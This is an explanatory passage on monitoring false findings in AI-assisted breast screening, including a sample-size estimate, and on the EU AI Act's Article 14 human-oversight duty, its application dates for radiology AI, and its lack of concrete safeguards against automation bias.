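Local monitoring needs follow-up to establish which findings were false, and enough patients to detect a change. By a standard calculation, a screening clinic that recalls 1.5% of healthy women would need about 10,800 healthy women before a rise to 2%, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A large centre could screen that many within a year or so. A single radiologist would usually read too few cases, although false findings may affect some radiologists far more than others.

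### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

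The EU's AI Act treats AI software for medical imaging as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. This includes most software that reports disease. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to makers of radiology AI. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they take effect for such devices on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

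Article 14 doesn't specify a method, such as an unaided first reading, or limit how often clinicians may accept false findings. When AI remotely identifies a person from biometric data such as a face, the article requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, but it has no such rule for medical images. A maker could try to comply by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, although no experiment has shown that awareness alone makes radiologists reject more false findings.
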